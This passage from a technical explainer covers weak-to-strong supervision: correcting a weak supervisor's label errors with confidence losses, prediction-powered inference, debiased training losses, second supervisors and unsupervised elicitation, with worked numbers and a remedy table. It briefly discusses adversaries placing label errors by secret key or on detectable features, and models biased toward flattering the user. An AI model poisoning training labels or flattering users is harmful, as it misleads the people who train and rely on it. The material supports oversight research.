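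The confidence loss reinforces the strong model's errors if the model is confidently wrong. On items with the hidden feature $Z$, plain training moves a strong model that detects $Z$ towards a probability of 0.44 for the true answer. With the confidence loss, the average target is $0.25 \times 0.44 + 0.75 = 0.86$ if the model's own answer is right, and $0.25 \times 0.44 = 0.11$ if it is wrong. The loss therefore helps only if the model still answers these items correctly when $\alpha$ rises. Consistent with this, Burns and colleagues found that the loss could reduce accuracy on datasets where larger models do worse than smaller ones even with correct labels.

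The right cutoff for rounding the strong model's predictions also depends on the share of examples whose true answer is "yes". Burns and colleagues set the cutoff so that half of each batch counts as "yes", because their datasets were balanced. For other datasets, they suggest estimating the share from the weak labels. If the weak supervisor labels too many or too few examples "yes" overall, the estimate will have the same bias.

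### Filtering and reweighting by predicted correctness

If a correctness predictor beats chance on held-out gold items, the team can treat each label according to its predicted error rate $e(x)$. It can reverse labels with a rate above 50% and delete the least reliable of the others, or it can keep every label and use $e(x)$ in the corrected training loss in place of the cluster's error rate.

Deleting labels is simpler but can remove the items most useful for training the strong model. Suppose the predictor identifies polite complaints and rude praise, on which the supervisor errs 24% of the time. Deleting them removes all the wrong labels, but also every example of a message whose tone and verdict disagree. The loss with $e(x)$ keeps these examples and correctly accounts for their errors if the predicted rates are accurate.

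The supervisor's confidence is a weak substitute for a predictor. Burns and colleagues kept only the supervisor's most confident 5% to 20% of labels in each class. This filtering helped when the supervisor was about 60% accurate, but stopped helping once accuracy reached 70% to 80%. The hidden-state predictor in *Trust Functions* did much better.

*DC-W2S* (Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues, 2026) estimates reliability without gold labels. The method collects several automatic judgements on each step of a chain of reasoning about genes. Each step gets one score for how much its own judgements agree and another for how much the judgements agree on its 20 nearest neighbours in an embedding. The method samples evenly from all four combinations of high and low scores, rather than keeping only the steps with high scores, because training mainly on the easy cases hurts generalization.

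The neighbour score relies on the same kind of smoothness as correcting labels by slice. If every neighbourhood has the same error rate, the score is just as likely to be high for wrong labels as for right ones. Agreement between judges can still help if their mistakes differ.

### Correcting an average without locating the errors

Sometimes a team needs only a total, such as the share of items whose true answer is yes. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, estimate it from both kinds of label:

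$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} w_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (y_i - w_i)$$

The first term is the average weak label over $N$ items. The second is the average difference between gold label $y_i$ and weak label $w_i$ on $n$ gold items. If the gold items are a random sample, the expected value is

$$\mathbb{E}[w] + \mathbb{E}[y] - \mathbb{E}[w] = \mathbb{E}[y]$$

The supervisor's average label cancels whether the errors fill two clusters, depend on $Z$ or follow an adversary's secret key.

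Suppose the true share of yeses is 50% and all 12,000 errors are yeses labeled "no". The weak labels then give a share of 38%, with a misleading margin of error of 0.3 points. About 120 yeses in the gold sample will have the weak label "no", so the second term adds 12 points and the estimate returns to about 50%.

The variance has two parts, which give a 95% margin of error of

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(y-w)}{n} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(w)}{N}}$$

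The second part is almost zero with 100,000 weak labels. The first part comes from the small gold sample, but it stays low if the supervisor is usually right, because $y-w$ is then usually zero. If errors are equally common in both directions, $\mathrm{Var}(y-w)$ is 0.12, while the variance of the gold labels is 0.25. The margin is therefore 2.2 points, compared with 3.1 points from 1,000 gold labels alone. Getting the same margin without weak labels would take about 2,000 gold labels.

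A bad supervisor makes this estimate worse than gold labels alone. With balanced errors, that happens once the error rate exceeds 25%, because $\mathrm{Var}(y-w)$ is then above 0.25. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by giving the weak labels an adjustable weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar y_n + \lambda\,(\bar w_N - \bar w_n)$$

The bars denote averages over the $n$ gold items or the $N$ others. The part in brackets is zero on average, so the estimate is unbiased for any fixed $\lambda$. Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives the original method, and $\lambda = 0$ uses only the gold labels. In the example with balanced errors, the best $\lambda$ is about 0.75, which reduces the margin to 2.0 points. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) suggests, as a rule of thumb, that weak labels reduce the number of gold labels needed by a fraction of roughly $R^2$, the squared correlation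 between weak and gold labels. Here $R^2$ is 58%, so about 420 gold labels would be enough where 1,000 would be needed without weak labels.

*How to deal with machine learning bias in economic history* (2026) explains that the correction is unbiased because of how the gold items are sampled, however inaccurate the model is. The sample doesn't have to be uniform, as long as the team knows each item's chance of selection and weights the item accordingly. A correctness predictor can therefore also help the team decide which items to sample more heavily. If it can separate the half of the items with a 24% error rate from the half with none, drawing 900 gold items from the first half and 100 from the second cuts the margin of error from 2.2 points to 1.6.

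The weak labels must also not depend on the gold labels used to correct them, or the remaining errors will look too rare. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) develops a method for cases where the same gold sample must both train the weak labeler and correct its labels. This method gives more precise results than splitting the sample between the two tasks.

### The same correction in training

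A training loss is also an average over items, so the same correction applies. For a model with parameters $\theta$ and loss $\ell_\theta$, the debiased loss is

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \ell_\theta(x_j, w_j) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[\ell_\theta(x_i, y_i) - \ell_\theta(x_i, w_i)\right]$$

For any fixed $\theta$, the expected loss on weak labels cancels, leaving the expected loss on true labels. *Doubly Robust Self-Training* (2023) introduced an early form of this debiased loss and compared it with the usual pooling of all the labels. The parameters that are best for the true labels minimize the debiased loss, at least locally, but they don't minimize the pooled loss.

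A debiased loss gives gold labels more weight than pooling them with weak labels does. *DeDPO* (2026), which applies such a loss to image generators, describes it as ordinary training on weak labels with an amplified correction on gold items. When 1,000 gold labels are pooled with 100,000 weak ones, they have little influence. The debiased loss counts each gold item about 100 times if the supervisor labeled it wrong, so 120 such items offset 12,000 errors in the weak labels.

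The correction can fix an error that nobody has identified. For example, suppose a strong model detects $Z$, and the supervisor labels "yes" on 44% of the items with $Z$ whose true answer is yes. The gold sample contains about 100 of these items, 56 of them with wrong weak labels, so the correction raises the average target from 0.44 to about 1.00, give or take 0.10. The model then learns the right answer. The team doesn't need to know about $Z$, because the strong model's own representation determines which other items a correction affects.

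Small groups do not benefit in this way. Most of the 600 ambiguous words have no gold label, so a model with a separate rule for every word gets no correction for those words. A word with one gold label gets a correction worth 100 items, although it occurs in only 20. The missing and oversized corrections balance on average across gold samples, but a model trained on any one sample will be wrong about most of the words.

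A flexible model can also lower the corrected loss without learning anything useful. With cross-entropy loss, if the supervisor wrote "no" and the gold label is "yes", the term in brackets equals minus the model's log-odds of "yes". The model can make this term arbitrarily negative by memorizing the item. The loss is unbiased for a model fixed in advance, but training picks a model that does well on these particular gold items. The team should therefore train few parameters or stop early, and check the result on separate gold labels.

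Even with a fixed model, the size of the gold sample limits precision. The weight $\lambda$ helps here too. *Don't fear the unlabelled* (2022) confirmed on CIFAR-10 that the debiased loss is unbiased at any $\lambda$ and that, at the best $\lambda$, its variance is no higher than with gold labels alone. *Prediction-Powered Semi-Supervised Learning with Online Power Tuning* (2025) adjusts $\lambda$ automatically during training. But Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prove in *ABC-Align* that, however many weak labels are used, the variance of such an unbiased gradient cannot fall below $S/n$, where $S$ is the part of the variation in the gold-label gradients that the weak-label gradients don't explain.

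Frankel and colleagues therefore accept some bias in exchange for less variance. In effect, they apply only a share $a$ of the correction. If $B$ is the size of the supervisor's bias, the best share is approximately

$$a^* = \frac{B^2}{B^2 + S/n}$$

In the yes-share example, $\sqrt{S/n}$ is about 1 point. A supervisor off by 12 points needs 99% of the correction, while one off by 1 point needs about half. But errors on a rare feature add little to the total bias, so this method may leave most of them uncorrected.

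They tested the methods by training a reward model on 80,000 preference pairs, 5% of which had gold labels. The weak labels came from three smaller reward models and one with random weights in its final layer. The table shows accuracy on held-out pairs.

| Supervisor's agreement with gold labels | Gold labels only | Pooled labels | Debiased loss | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
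| 74% | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| 66% | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| 50% | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

Pooling helps with a good supervisor but does harm with a poor one. The debiased loss never does worse than gold labels alone, as the theory predicts. ABC-Align's results are harder to explain. It gains 5 points from a supervisor at chance, although its theory implies almost no gain from uninformative labels. It also does better with the 74% supervisor than with the 82% one. Part of its advantage may come from regularization or noise rather than from the weak labels.

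In *Prediction-Powered Regression via Calibration*, Su, Zhou and Huang (2026) use gold labels to calibrate the weak ones, then train on both with different weights. They prove that this can beat the best worst-case result possible without weak labels, but the proof covers only smooth functions.

### When gold labels alone are better

Weak labels are useful only if they provide information that the gold labels don't. In the $Z$ example, the roughly 100 gold labels on true yeses with $Z$ are all "yes", so gold labels alone give a target of exactly 1.00. Adding the weak labels only introduces the uncertainty of 0.10. If the strong model already separates true yeses from true noes and only has to learn which is which, a few hundred gold labels can be enough.

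Li and Cai prove a related result for linear models. Combining weak and gold labels beats any method that uses gold labels alone if two conditions hold: gold labels are few relative to the complexity of what the model has to learn, and the best combination of supervisors captures most of the true signal. If either condition fails, the weak labels may not be worth using.

A team can find out whether gold labels alone work better by training one model on only those labels and comparing it with the others on held-out gold items. The gold-only model may not need to be very accurate. A strong model that detects $Z$ has a 20% error rate after plain training on all 100,000 weak labels, so the gold-only model is better than that one if its error rate is below 20%.

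### Recording new information about the inputs

When the embedding lacks the feature that explains the errors, someone has to supply it. The feature might be the largest number in a text, the source of a document or the time an annotator took. Experts can suggest candidates by comparing pairs of gold items from the same cluster, one that the supervisor labeled correctly and one that it got wrong. Recording a candidate for all 100,000 items is worthwhile only if a small gold sample first shows that it is linked to the errors. For example, if the team records $Z$ for 100 gold items, about 20 will have it, and the supervisor will be wrong on about 11 of those and on only 1 of the other 80.

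### Adding a supervisor with different blind spots

A second supervisor can help even if nobody knows what the first one misses. Suppose the team gets a second label for every item and keeps only the items on which the two supervisors agree. The table compares two candidates for the second supervisor, each with an error rate of 12%. One shares the first supervisor's weakness for $Z$ but otherwise makes independent errors, and the other makes errors at random.

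| Second supervisor | Wrong labels among those kept | Wrong labels among those kept with $Z$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 56% |
| Same weakness for $Z$ | 7% | 62% |
| Random slips | 1.8% | 15% |

With a shared weakness, the dataset looks cleaner overall but gets worse on the items that matter, and a strong model that detects $Z$ would still learn the wrong answers to those items. The supervisor that makes random mistakes brings the error rate on them well below 50%, so the strong model would answer them correctly.

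Goel and colleagues developed a measure of how similar two models' mistakes are. For yes/no answers without probabilities, it reduces to

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of items on which the models agree and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected from their accuracy if their errors were independent. Two supervisors with the same weakness for $Z$ score 0.46, and the pair in the last row of the table scores 0. For questions with more than two options, the full measure counts two different wrong answers as disagreement, and it uses the models' probabilities.

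The measure helps predict weak-to-strong performance. In 12 pairs of models on 15 tasks, the strong model gained more from its supervisor's labels when the two made less similar mistakes, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain. Much of this reflected differences in accuracy, and controlling for them weakened the correlation to −0.35. Strong models also learned things from their supervisors' labels that they did not learn from correct labels. On test questions that the supervisor got right and a strong model trained on true labels got wrong, the strong model trained on weak labels was right 42% of the time.

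Supervisors that make different mistakes may be getting harder to find. Goel and colleagues compared 130 language models' answers to two sets of difficult multiple-choice questions. Among models from different developers with similar accuracy, mistakes were more alike at higher levels of accuracy, and harder questions did not explain the trend. Those models date from early 2025 or before, so the pattern may have changed. A team that replaces one capable language model with another company's can't assume that the new model will avoid the old one's mistakes. A person, a keyword rule or a measurement may help more, even with a higher error rate.

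Similarity between models also biases how they judge each other's answers. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the free-text answers of other models, without access to the correct solutions. Judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes like their own, even after controlling for accuracy. A judge that shares the supervisor's weakness will therefore tend to approve the supervisor's wrong labels.

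Several supervisors can sometimes replace gold labels. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) corrects estimates using multiple imperfect measurements of the same quantity. But Li and Cai show that comparing supervisors can't reveal an error they all share, because it cancels in every comparison. Two supervisors may also look very different because of errors that training would remove, yet share the one weakness that the strong model copies.

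### Relying on the strong model's own consistency

The strong model may already encode the correct answers, in which case the team could try to extract them without the weak labels. Unsupervised elicitation methods attempt this by searching for answers that are consistent with one another. Contrast-consistent search trains a linear classifier on a model's internal activations to give a statement and its negation confident, opposite scores. Internal coherence maximization searches for a set of labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. In earlier work, fine-tuning on labels from internal coherence maximization could match fine-tuning on gold labels when training sets were small.

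But properties other than truth also give consistent answers. For example, whether a statement is left-wing also divides statements neatly into two groups. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a dataset contains such a property. Most of its experiments used Llama 3.1 8B, and it replaced internal coherence maximization with a procedure that needs less compute and has similar accuracy.

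In one experiment, each school mathematics problem came with a correct and an incorrect solution, and the researchers added an irrelevant feature to one of the two at random. When the feature was a character who agreed with the solution, most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy. Most lost less than 5 points when it was extra punctuation, and less than 2 when it was a change of tense. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the loss depends on how salient the feature is, meaning how prominently the model represents it.

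A second experiment used political statements whose truth was unrelated to their political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was true, nearly every method's answers matched the statement's political leaning better than its truth. Only combinations of many classifiers based on principal components avoided this. On news comments, most methods tracked toxicity at least as well as sexual explicitness, even when the prompt asked about explicitness.

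The methods also performed poorly when one answer was rare. The task was to tell malicious computer commands from safe ones after training on examples that were 99% or 100% safe. No unsupervised method had an AUC above 0.75. A classifier trained on labeled examples of a much easier task reached 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model, but only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one. Combining methods or averaging many classifiers helped only in some cases.

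Canavan and colleagues did not test fine-tuning or the confidence loss, so their results don't directly show how well either would work. But the confidence loss also reinforces the model's existing predictions, and a salient feature could distort those in the same way. The risk is greatest when the supervisor relies on that feature too. For example, if both models are biased toward answers that flatter the user, the strong model's answers will seem to confirm the wrong labels.

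Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures can go unnoticed when nobody has gold labels for the task. Even 200 gold labels would expose a method that tracks political leaning, because its accuracy on them would be close to 50%, with a margin of error of 7 points.

### Matching the remedy to the error

The right first step depends on which of the six kinds of error the team suspects.

| Kind of error | First remedy | What it requires | What can go wrong |
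|---|---|---|---|
| Random slips | More weak labels, or repeated labels for the same items | A supervisor whose slips really are random | Long training memorizes the slips |
| Slight tilt | An error table for "longer" and "shorter" instead of "first" and "second" | Someone who thinks of checking the preference | Other preferences remain |
| Many small slices | A second supervisor that doesn't use the same word list | Different blind spots | Both supervisors misread the same words |
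| Combination of features | A correctness predictor, with its error rates in the training loss | Enough gold labels to learn the combination | Deleting doubtful labels removes the items that teach it |
| Dropped feature | The debiased loss, then recording the feature if someone can guess it | Gold items that have the feature | The strong model memorizes the gold items |
| Adversarial placement | Gold labels on the topics an attacker would target, and a new supervisor | Control over which items get gold labels | Nothing guarantees full recovery |

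Errors that an adversary places with a secret key need no special correction, because they average out like random errors. If the adversary instead targets a feature that the strong model can detect, the errors are harder to handle, and replacing the supervisor is safer than trying to repair its labels.

When the team can't tell which kind it has, it can try several remedies and compare the resulting models, but the remedies and the comparison all draw on the same 1,000 gold labels. Suppose the team keeps 300 for the comparison. If two models give different answers on 10% of items, the difference in their accuracy has a margin of error of about 3.6 points. That is small enough to recognize a model that fails on every item with $Z$, but too large to choose between remedies whose results differ by a point or two.
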